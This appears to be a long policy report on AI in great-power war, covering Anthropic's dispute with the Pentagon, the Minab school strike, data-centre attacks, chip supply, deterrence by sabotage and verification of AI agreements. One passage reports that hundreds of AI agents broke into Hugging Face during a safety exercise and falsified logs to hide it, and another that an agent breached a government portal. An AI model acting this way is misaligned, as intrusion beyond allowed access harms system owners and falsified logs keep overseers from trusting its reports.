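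A rule that allows any lawful use is only as protective as the law, and wars can change what courts permit. During World War II, American officials used census data to find where Japanese Americans lived, and in 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the order excluding them from the West Coast. AI could make a similar programme much faster and harder to avoid. Anthropic's restrictions would add only a contractual barrier to such misuse, because the company could not see how the military used Claude or enforce the restrictions technically.

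On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and a ban on military contractors doing any business with the company. The government normally applies the supply chain risk label to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The formal designations followed on 3 March.

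The United States attacked Iran the day after the announcement and kept using Claude during the campaign. Trump had given the Pentagon six months to phase it out. The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* reports that Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, the military's main software for planning strikes, and quotes Michael as saying that it was "not just Outlook", the email program, which staff could delete. On 11 September the Pentagon still had classified work to move off Claude and expected to finish by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

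This slow removal is worrying because any military that discovered a serious flaw in an AI model during a war might have to choose between continuing to use it and losing a system its planners relied on. It could probably switch the model off faster than the Pentagon phased out Claude, but people could die if it did so in the middle of an attack.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the government on 25 September. The National Law Review explains the differences between the laws and the rulings.

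| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law require bad intent? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because of a contract dispute |
| Result | Struck down | Upheld, 2–1 |

Lin found that the government could choose another supplier but had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a proper chance to respond. She saw no evidence of a plan to sabotage Claude. The Pentagon tested each version before using it, and Anthropic could not alter or shut down a deployed model. She also noted that, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Meanwhile, other parts of the government were discussing cooperation on Mythos, Anthropic's new model for cybersecurity.

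The appeals court agreed that Lin could reasonably find no bad motive but did not think the second law required one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously the danger that an overly restricted model might stop working and cause a military operation to fail. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now exclude any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked.

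The war also affected the case more directly. In April, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it reviewed it. The judges gave heavy weight to the military's need to choose its own AI suppliers during "an active military conflict", and said the harm to Anthropic was mostly financial. They had not yet ruled on whether the designation was legal. In a longer war, a restriction on an AI company could do much of its damage before a court ruled on its legality.

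The majority in the September ruling held that training Claude not to do certain tasks counted as manipulating the product. Developers use the same kind of training to stop models from helping people make biological weapons. The government might never object to that safeguard, but the ruling gives companies that want military contracts a reason to be cautious about training models to refuse.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings before.

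Michael has not softened his position. On 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for war activities (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He complained that the company would not allow weapons development or battlefield management, a broader complaint than the two restrictions in Lin's account of the negotiations would support.

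### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In July it said its military contracts ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On paper, these limits cover both uses that Anthropic refused, plus a third.

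The similarity makes the designation harder to explain by the restrictions alone. The difference may be in who interprets the restrictions. OpenAI said companies should help inform decisions about military AI but not make them alone, while the Pentagon accused Anthropic of wanting a veto. Amodei had dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal message. OpenAI's published summary does not settle that argument, because it leaves out what happens if the company and the Pentagon disagree about whether a use is allowed.

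Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised similar concerns. This competition weakens any one company's restrictions. If five companies can supply a model and four insist on a safeguard, the military can still buy from the fifth. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that in AI development, too, the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone.

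### Secrecy and state direction

Military secrecy can prevent even a model's developer from seeing how it behaves. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security agencies, assigned risk scores to users' requests, but Anthropic could not read the scores or the requests. If the model began to behave strangely in classified work, Anthropic would learn of it only if someone in government noticed and told the company, and outside evaluators would know even less.

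Secrecy also makes it harder for a rival to steal a model or discover its weaknesses. Government testers with security clearances can examine uses that outsiders can't see, but they may work for officials who want the system in service quickly. The Soviet military knew what its Sverdlovsk plant made but kept that information from the doctors treating anthrax victims. An AI failure could similarly recur in several agencies if the first to encounter it classified its report.

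In a great-power war, a government might go further and direct an AI company's work or take over the company. It could force competing companies to share safety research, protect their models from spies and move computing power from consumer products to testing. In the race model, merging teams also lowers the chance of disaster, from 73% with three teams to 60% with two, assuming full enmity and µ = 0.8.

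A government could also use the same powers to remove safeguards. If it controlled the strongest models, it could use them to monitor critics, and employees who objected might face wartime secrecy laws. It could also order developers to drop precautions they thought necessary to keep control of a new model. Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon because it had many other customers, and it later went public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A company under wartime orders might not be able to refuse.

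### AI targeting in Ukraine

In Ukraine, electronic jamming has pushed both armies towards more autonomous drones. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot just before an attack, so some drones use software that steers them to the target on its own once the pilot has chosen it. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

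A person still usually chooses the drone's target, but jamming may stop that person from calling off the attack if a civilian appears. Public data on mistaken strikes are too thin to show whether guidance software makes them more or less common. Better guidance might reduce hits on the wrong building, but it might also make it easier to launch more attacks. A war between the United States and China would probably involve heavier jamming over longer distances, giving both sides more reason to let drones operate without a pilot.

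### The school strike in Iran

On 28 February, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. By about 2017 it had its own walls and entrances, but the main American targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. In 2019 an analyst noted changes at the site in a separate system, but the note never reached the main database, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which draws on a Bloomberg investigation.

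Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg the order for an overwhelming assault had left less time to check targets. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. The Pentagon had also cut staff who worked on protecting civilians. Some personnel relied too heavily on Maven, the strike-planning software, and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

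CNN's sources said the targeting platform contained warnings to recheck old intelligence, which officials ignored for "expediency" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)). If so, people under pressure chose to skip a useful safeguard. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed human error. Maven drew on Claude, but there is no public evidence that Claude chose the school.

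The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry into the Minab strike by 23 October, and AI's exact role remained unresolved, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). That article cites Bloomberg's report that Maven recommended the school as a target. Even if Maven did, AI most likely helped people act quickly on a mistake already in their records.

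AI can increase the number of such errors without making any single decision worse. If 1% of the entries in a target database are wrong, a force that attacks 100 of the listed targets will make about one mistake. If AI lets it attack 1,000 in the same time, it will make about ten, unless people use some of the time saved to check the entries.

American commanders said that humans made the final decisions about what to attack. The Minab strike shows that this may do little to protect civilians when officers have to approve targets quickly and trust the software to catch errors. Promises to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons depend on a similar check. The strike provides less evidence about the risk of losing control of AI, since Maven was not acting against its operators' wishes.

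Iran was also not a serious competitor in frontier AI, so the war cannot show how two leading AI powers would behave if they fought each other. The Pentagon was already hurrying before the attack, mainly because it saw AI as a long-term race. In a war with China, it would face that race and the pressure of combat at once.

### The case for speed and state control

Armies have good reasons to dislike restrictions they cannot predict. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military needs certainty from a supplier whose technology is essential to its operations. A model that refuses an order at the wrong moment can endanger soldiers and civilians. There is also a democratic argument, since voters can remove a government that misuses AI but have no such power over a company's executives.

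These arguments support clear rules and testing more than removing every restriction. The Pentagon could, for example, agree on limits before a war and test whether a model follows them under combat conditions. It also has its own reason to demand reliable AI, because a faulty weapon can kill the troops using it. But Hegseth listed testing as an obstacle, which suggests that the desire for speed can outweigh that interest.

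Falling behind in AI is also a risk, because a state with much better AI might defeat its rival's cyber defences or win a war before the rival could catch up. If leaders think the rival would impose a permanent dictatorship, they could reasonably accept some risk of an AI accident to prevent it.

In the race model, restraint by one side hurts that side most when its rival cannot verify it. In the wartime example, both states choose a safety effort of 0.4. If one secretly switches to full precautions while the other stays at 0.4, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 3%, while the chance of disaster falls only from 60% to 58%. But if it can prove to its rival that it has taken full precautions and will keep them in place, the rival's best response is to raise its own safety effort to about 0.79. The chance of disaster then falls to 15%, and the state that took full precautions still wins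 27% of the time. Even given its hostility to the rival, it is better off than in the original race.

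## Chips, data centres and AI agreements between rival powers

AI depends on compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run models. A few factories make the best chips, and companies install them by the thousand in buildings too large to hide. A rival can therefore attack compute, but inspectors could also find the data centres and count the chips if governments agreed to limit AI.

### Where the chips and data centres are

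American companies such as Nvidia design most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them. In 2021, the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, estimated that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced processors. In 2024, they estimated Taiwan's share at 69% and expected it to fall below half by 2032 as factories open in Arizona and elsewhere. Nearly all the remaining capacity was in South Korea, which also makes most of the special memory that AI chips need.

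Each large data centre holds a great deal of expensive equipment, and the fences and guards that keep out intruders cannot stop missiles. One gigawatt of AI computing, which uses about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces, costs $30–50 billion, according to *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026). *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the cooling units and generators often stand in the open, and that an attacker who destroys enough of them can shut down the site without hitting a server.

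### Iran's strikes on Amazon

Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, the second day of the war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged the same morning. Amazon reported structural damage, power cuts and water damage from firefighting (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*). Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region.

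The outages stayed local because Amazon spreads its services over several sites, and it told customers to move their work to other regions. A company training a frontier model could not move its work as easily, because training needs thousands of chips constantly exchanging data.

Sources disagree about which sites Iran meant to hit. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, judges it highly likely that Iran chose the Emirati sites deliberately, and attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris from a nearby strike. Amazon also said a drone had landed near the Bahrain site. But Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to identify how such centres support the enemy's military and intelligence work. Fars may have been presenting accidental damage as a planned strike.

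The American military uses Amazon's cloud, including to run Claude. No outside source has shown that the strikes affected military work, and RUSI thinks Iran probably did not know whether these sites handled any. RUSI suggests that Iran also wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf and disrupt daily life. Another Iranian agency published a list of "legitimate targets" that included offices and infrastructure of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

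The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar together plan 8–10 gigawatts of AI computing. Soliman argued in May that these plans would survive because the region still had cheap energy and governments willing to wait for returns on their investment. Some American technology companies were waiting to see how the war went, while the investment firm Brookfield said its $20 billion partnership in Qatar would go ahead. Gulf officials told Soliman that they would not slow down, but they would have said this anyway to reassure investors.

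Soliman also points out that Gulf defences stopped about 95% of Iran's 5,208 drones and 93% of its 2,201 ballistic missiles. A single valuable site could still be vulnerable. If each drone independently had a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 60 at the site would have a 95% chance of at least one hit.

Bombing data centres in the American interior would be much harder for China than reaching the Gulf was for Iran, and China would risk retaliation from a nuclear power. It might prefer cyberattacks or sabotage of the power supply. American data centres in Asia would be easier to hit.

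### Chip supply in a war over Taiwan

China could stop Taiwan's chip production without attacking a factory. Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy and usually stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, so a blockade could soon leave the factories short of power. China would also gain little by capturing the factories, because they need foreign chemicals, software and spare parts. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML, the Dutch company that makes their most important machines, could disable those machines remotely.

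Suppose that the world's AI compute would double every year in peacetime, quadrupling in two years. If war stopped production in Taiwan and only production elsewhere continued, 8% or 31% of the total on the two published estimates, compute would grow to between 1.2 and 1.9 times its pre-war level over the same period. That is roughly a third to a half of what the world would have had in peacetime. This assumes that no data centres are destroyed and that South Korea's factories keep working, which they might not if the war spread.

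The United States would lose mostly future chips, while China could lose access to chips it already uses, because Chinese companies rent many of theirs in foreign data centres. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that these rented chips could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later (reported in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

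If the war cut off a quarter of China's compute while the American total grew by 8–31% in the first year, China would have to add new chips worth 33–56% of its pre-war compute to keep its pre-war ratio to the American total. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In a long war the advantage could shift to China, because its own factories don't depend on Taiwan. But those factories still depend on foreign equipment. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China.

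Any account of how this would affect AI progress is conjecture. Training larger models would probably become harder within a year or two, but existing chips would keep working, and researchers could look for methods that use fewer of them. Governments would probably reserve scarce chips for intelligence, cyberattacks and weapons, so military AI could advance while consumer services got worse. Countries without large data centres might lose access to the best models.

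Slower growth in compute could reduce the risk of losing control of AI by giving safety researchers more time. But the same war would encourage secrecy and shorter tests. Governments might also spend heavily on new chip factories, which would speed up AI development once they opened.

Some analysts think Taiwan's chip factories help to prevent a war, because everyone would suffer if they closed. American export controls weaken that argument, since China has less to lose if it cannot buy the best Taiwanese chips. New factories in Arizona could also eventually give the United States less reason to defend Taiwan.

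### The temptation to strike first

A state might attack because it expects a rival's AI to give the rival lasting dominance. The rival could promise to use its AI peacefully, but nobody could enforce that promise once the rival was strong enough to ignore everyone else. Such an attack is preventive because the attacker is responding to a future in which it could no longer defend itself, rather than to an imminent invasion.

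Suppose leaders think domination by a rival would be five times as bad as the war an attack would start. They will then think an attack is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of domination by more than 20 percentage points. They could be wrong about both numbers, and a government that wrongly believes its rival is close to a breakthrough has the same reason to attack as one that is right. An attack that delays the rival by six months may not reduce the chance of domination at all, unless the attacker can use that time to catch up or negotiate.

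States have sometimes attacked a rival's nuclear programme and sometimes held back. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by expanding its secret weapons programme. In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first bomb test, but decided against it. China's bomb did not give it dominance over the United States, so the fear that might have justified a war turned out to be exaggerated. AI could differ if a lead in it became permanent, but nobody knows whether it would.

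### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed using this temptation to keep the peace. Under their scheme, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each great power would threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that endangered its survival, so no one would try to win outright.

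They assume that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task, could invent weapons fast enough to overcome even nuclear deterrence. Rivals could not trust that state to hold back, and would also be in danger if it lost control of the AI. The most likely route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers.

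The next premise is that states can stop such a project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that large data centres are hard to put underground, that most AI companies have poor security and that powerful states could block chip supplies for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take money and time that a company needs to stay competitive. They conclude that states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and that clear warnings, graduated responses and eventually inspections would make those threats less dangerous.

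MIRI, a Californian institute that wants frontier AI development stopped, doubts in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a government could detect the danger in time. Even developers struggle to predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it after training. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish what it cannot detect. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already spy on one another's technology and that poor security makes AI companies easy targets. Spying would give governments some warning, but it may not show whether a company is about to automate its research or only boasting about it.

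It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford argues that nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion. But a company can hand its research over to AI gradually, and no single step may look serious enough to justify an attack. One critic, David Abecassis, warns that the final stage could take only days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja think it would probably take months or years. They also note that American generals have threatened a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack without saying how severe. That vagueness may deter a sudden attack on a power grid, but it is less useful against gradual progress in AI.

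Sabotage may not stop a project either. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. According to MIRI, the Stuxnet computer worm destroyed only about 11% of the Iranian uranium centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises a MIRI analyst had seen, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both countries' projects without stopping either. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, add that a state loses its programme whether it gives in or is attacked, so it may as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage is still useful if it makes a rival spend money on protection or avoid its riskiest methods.

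The most serious objection is that sabotage could escalate. If cyberattacks fail, the attacker must either give up or do something worse, such as bombing a data centre or attacking targets unrelated to AI. Bad intelligence could also lead to an attack on a harmless project. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself. *Against racing to AGI* partly supports this reply, finding that both racing and deterrence make escalation more likely. It predicts that deterrence will be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will make dangerous projects easier to build, but argues that the delay could still leave more time for technical safety work.

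That reply shows that MAIM might be better than an unrestrained race, but not that announcing it would make anyone safer. A government that has publicly promised to sabotage a rival may feel obliged to do so on weak evidence. MIRI proposes setting the limit much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which are easier to see than a model's abilities. This would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI, and China and the United States would both have to accept it.

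The threat of attacks on data centres would also deter much less once a great-power war had begun, because a government that expects such attacks anyway has little reason to restrain its AI projects.

### Export controls in late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. The best chip China can now buy, with a licence, is Nvidia's H200. Bessent said on 20 November that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s, and Nvidia has said it has stopped selling them to China, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

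A rule in force since 19 November also covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides companies based in China or certain other countries with more computing power than about 760 H200 chips, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The rule also applies to chips already installed abroad if their use changes.

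Most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the American law firm Holland & Knight, also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. Gulf AI plans therefore depend on American permission to import chips as well as on air defences.

Congress may go further. By 3 December its leaders had agreed to include three bills in the annual defence package, which has passed every year for half a century. The bills would restrict sales of chips and chipmaking machines to China and require exported chips to have a way to check whether anyone has diverted them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how reports of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset increased support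 for tighter controls.

China has threatened countermeasures against the November rule. It could again restrict exports of rare earths or of metals such as gallium and germanium. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* predicts that tension will rise before a trade truce runs out in January. Export controls probably slow China's AI programme, which could reduce the pressure on American developers to rush. The controls also give Chinese leaders more reason to fear that the United States will use a lead in AI to dominate them.

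### What an AI agreement would need

Rival states would first have to agree on what to limit. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI research agenda, says the limits might cover training new models, modifying existing ones or running them. If a small modification could make a model dangerous, inspectors would have to watch far more chips than if only huge training runs posed a risk.

They would then need to find the chips and check what the chips were being used for. A data centre's electricity use gives some information about this without exposing its software. If something looked wrong, inspectors could visit the site or examine its records. Military sites would be the hardest to check, because a government may run AI there on the same machines that hold its secrets.

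An agreement would also have to give inspectors enough time to catch a cheat. Suppose it banned training runs larger than 10²⁶ calculations, and a good chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. A secret site with 10,000 such chips would need about 290 days to reach the limit, while one with 100,000 would need about 29. If better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with a third of the calculations, the smaller site could train it in about 96 days. As algorithms improved, the limit would have to fall and inspectors would have to look for smaller sites.

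The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills in the defence package, could produce some of the necessary technology. Rehman (2026), a writer with no legal background, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March version offers "periodic" inspections as one of several options and does not require them to be unannounced. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move smuggled chips elsewhere. The bill also gives officials up to a year to require any tracking or inspection.

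China would be unlikely to trust American tracking devices. In 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and shutdown features in its chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had such features. In a joint system, both countries would need to test the devices for hidden functions.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments are far from any agreement of this kind. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to test advanced models before release and keep them under human control. But he didn't say whether the incident channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

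Recent accidents show why a US-China channel for AI incidents might be useful. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If agents from an American company got into a Chinese power grid in the same way, Beijing might reasonably suspect a deliberate attack.

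Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that besides setting up a phone line, the United States and China would each have to make their own companies report serious incidents, agree on which ones to pass on and employ technical staff to handle them. The two governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

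Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day of their nuclear declaration with Vladimir Putin. According to Bessent, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Chinese state media reported only that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Under Bessent's version, an officer could still approve an attack and let AI choose all the targets. It also has no means of verification, and inspectors would struggle to check compliance because a software change can remove a human from a decision without visibly changing the weapon.

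### Which parts could survive a war

No state has tried to keep an AI agreement going during a war, so the table gives only rough judgements.

| Part of an agreement | In a great-power war |
|---|---|
| Incident channel | Could survive, because it needs only staff and a secure link |
| Limits on dangerous AI projects | Each side might keep some for its own safety |
| Chip tracking | Owners could block the signals, but old records would still help |
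| Inspections of data centres | Would almost certainly stop |
| Limits on chipmaking equipment | Could continue as sanctions against the enemy |

Inspections of data centres, like inspections of bomber bases, could help an enemy choose targets. Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres will make governments more careful about revealing where their most important computers are and what they run.

An incident channel would also be less useful in wartime, because each side would already be launching deliberate cyberattacks. If one government blamed an attack on an escaped AI agent, the claim could be true or an excuse to gain time. That government could support its claim with technical records, but those might reveal how its AI works. The claim would be easier to believe if the two governments had already used the channel for small accidents in peacetime and found each other's reports accurate.

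## Where attention, money and institutions go in and after a war

War competes with work on other catastrophic risks for leaders' time, public money and skilled people. Governments can borrow money, and they can train more virologists in five or ten years, but they cannot add hours to a leader's day. Even an AI incident channel that costs almost nothing to run is of little use if the official who should answer it is busy with a war.

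When leaders are short of time, work that needs a new decision suffers most. An established vaccine programme can run for years without a president's attention because it has its own staff and budget, but a new treaty usually needs a head of government to overrule the departments that object to it. In the autumn of 1918, Woodrow Wilson was occupied with winning the war and planning the peace. The historian John Barry found no public statement by him about the influenza pandemic.

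Money is less of an obstacle to some of this work than it seems. In the second year of the war in Ukraine, Founders Pledge estimated that total philanthropic funding for nuclear security was about $30 million a year, an amount the world's armed forces spend in under six minutes. Budget cuts matter more for expensive protection, such as vaccine factories or laboratories that track disease in dozens of countries.

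War removes skilled people from their fields in several ways. In 1915 a sniper at Gallipoli killed Henry Moseley, a 27-year-old British physicist whose experiments had explained the order of the periodic table. More often, governments move experts to war work. For example, someone who can test an AI model for dangerous abilities can probably also help build a cyberweapon. Experts also leave when their field loses funding, and not all of them will come back if the funding is restored three years later.

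### How one crisis crowds out another

The best measurement of how big news diverts help from other problems comes from natural disasters. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, examined about 5,000 disasters between 1968 and 2002. The United States was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games. The Olympics don't change how much help disaster victims need, so they probably reduced relief by pushing disasters out of the news. A war produces far more news than the Olympics, and for longer, but the study did not measure the effect of wars separately.

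Public concern about a problem seems to fall less than news coverage does when a new crisis arrives. Psychologists have suggested that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that a new fear displaces an old one. Darrick Evensen and colleagues (2021) tested this by asking 1,858 people in Britain about climate change in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after Covid-19 arrived. Concern had barely fallen. A war might have a different effect, and people can stay worried about a problem after their government has stopped working on it.

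Two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Democratic leaders in the US Congress removed $15.6 billion in pandemic funding, mostly for vaccines, treatments and tests, from a large spending bill (Fram, 2022, *House Democrats abandon COVID spending plans*). Members had objected that the measure would take back pandemic money already promised to their states. In the same few days, aid for Ukraine and its neighbours grew from the $10 billion Joe Biden had requested to $13.6 billion.

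The war made the rest of the bill urgent, which left Congress less time to settle the argument over the states' funds, but it did not use up the pandemic money. A government shutdown was also due that Friday, so Congress might have dropped the money even without the war.

### Military budgets since 2022

World military spending reached a record $2,887 billion in 2025, 2.9% more than in 2024 after inflation, according to SIPRI (2026). US spending fell because the US government approved no new money for military aid to Ukraine. Spending in the rest of the world rose by 9.2%.

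| Country | 2025 spending ($ billion) | Change from 2024 | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 954 | −7.5% | 3.1% |
| China | 336 | +7.4% | 1.7% |
| Russia | 190 | +5.9% | 7.5% |
| Germany | 114 | +24% | 2.3% |
| India | 92 | +8.9% | 2.3% |
| Ukraine | 84 | +20% | 40% |
| World | 2,887 | +2.9% | 2.5% |

The fall in US military spending will probably be brief, since Congress has approved more than $1 trillion for 2026, according to Arab News' *Global military spending rises 2.9 percent despite US decline over Ukraine freeze* (2026).

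Governments worldwide spent an average of 6.9% of their budgets on their armed forces in 2025, slightly less than the year before. But Russia spends 20%, the highest share SIPRI has recorded there, and its civilian social budget has shrunk steadily since 2022. Germany has put off much of the choice between military and civilian spending by borrowing. In 2025 it exempted military spending above 1% of GDP from its constitutional debt limit, so future taxpayers will bear more of the cost.

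Research across many countries suggests that health care often loses funding when military spending rises. *Rebalancing Military Spending Towards Achieving Sustainable Development* (Tian and Liang, 2025) cites studies that link a 1% rise in military spending to an almost equal percentage fall in publicly funded health services. This is a correlation, and something else could cause both changes. A rebellion, for example, could lead a government to buy more weapons while reducing its tax revenue.

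These budgets are mostly from countries at peace. At the height of World War II the United States spent more than a third of its GDP on the military, and Ukraine spends a larger share now. Ukraine can do so because other governments pay for many of its civilian services, but in a great-power war the richest donors would be fighting too.

### Which aid cuts paid for defence

Foreign aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1% in 2025 to $174.3 billion, the largest annual drop on record, and the OECD (2026) projects a further fall of 5.8% in 2026. The United States alone accounted for three-quarters of the 2025 drop, according to IISD's *ODA in Historic Decline*, and its military spending fell in the same year, so rising military budgets are unlikely to explain most of the drop. The Independent attributes the American cuts to the Trump administration's ideology and the British ones to defence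 spending.

In 2022, at the start of the war, donors had also increased aid, by 14%, while their military spending rose by only 1.4%, according to SIPRI. Part of the extra aid went to Ukraine and to refugees living in the donor countries, so the larger total did not mean more aid for other recipients. In 2025 Ukraine received $44.9 billion, including money from EU institutions. That is the most any country has ever received in a year, and more than donor governments gave directly to all the least developed countries combined.

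Britain did cut aid to pay for defence. In February 2025 the UK government announced that it would fund higher defence spending by reducing aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income (*Prime Minister sets out biggest sustained increase in defence spending*). It told Full Fact that this would free £6.1 billion (*UK defence spending*). ISGlobal, a health research institute in Barcelona, attributes the previous cut, from 0.7% to 0.5%, to the economic damage from Covid-19, so war was not the cause.

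The latest cut to UK aid has already closed the Fleming Fund, which had helped countries in Africa and Asia track drug-resistant infections since 2015 (CIDRAP, *UK government shutters aid program*). Merron, a health minister, told Parliament that the fund closed because the government was reducing aid to meet security and defence needs (*Fleming Fund*, 2025).

Defence spending led less directly to two other losses, because it shrank the total aid budget and ministers then chose which programmes to cut. In *Official Development Assistance (ODA) programme allocations 2026/27*, Cooper (2026) announced as foreign secretary that Britain would stop paying into the Global Polio Eradication Initiative and the Pandemic Fund, which helps poorer countries prepare for outbreaks. She said the aim was to put money into the most effective investments. In its own assessment, FCDO (2026), the Foreign Office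 acknowledged that ending the two contributions brings "heightened risks of disease outbreaks".

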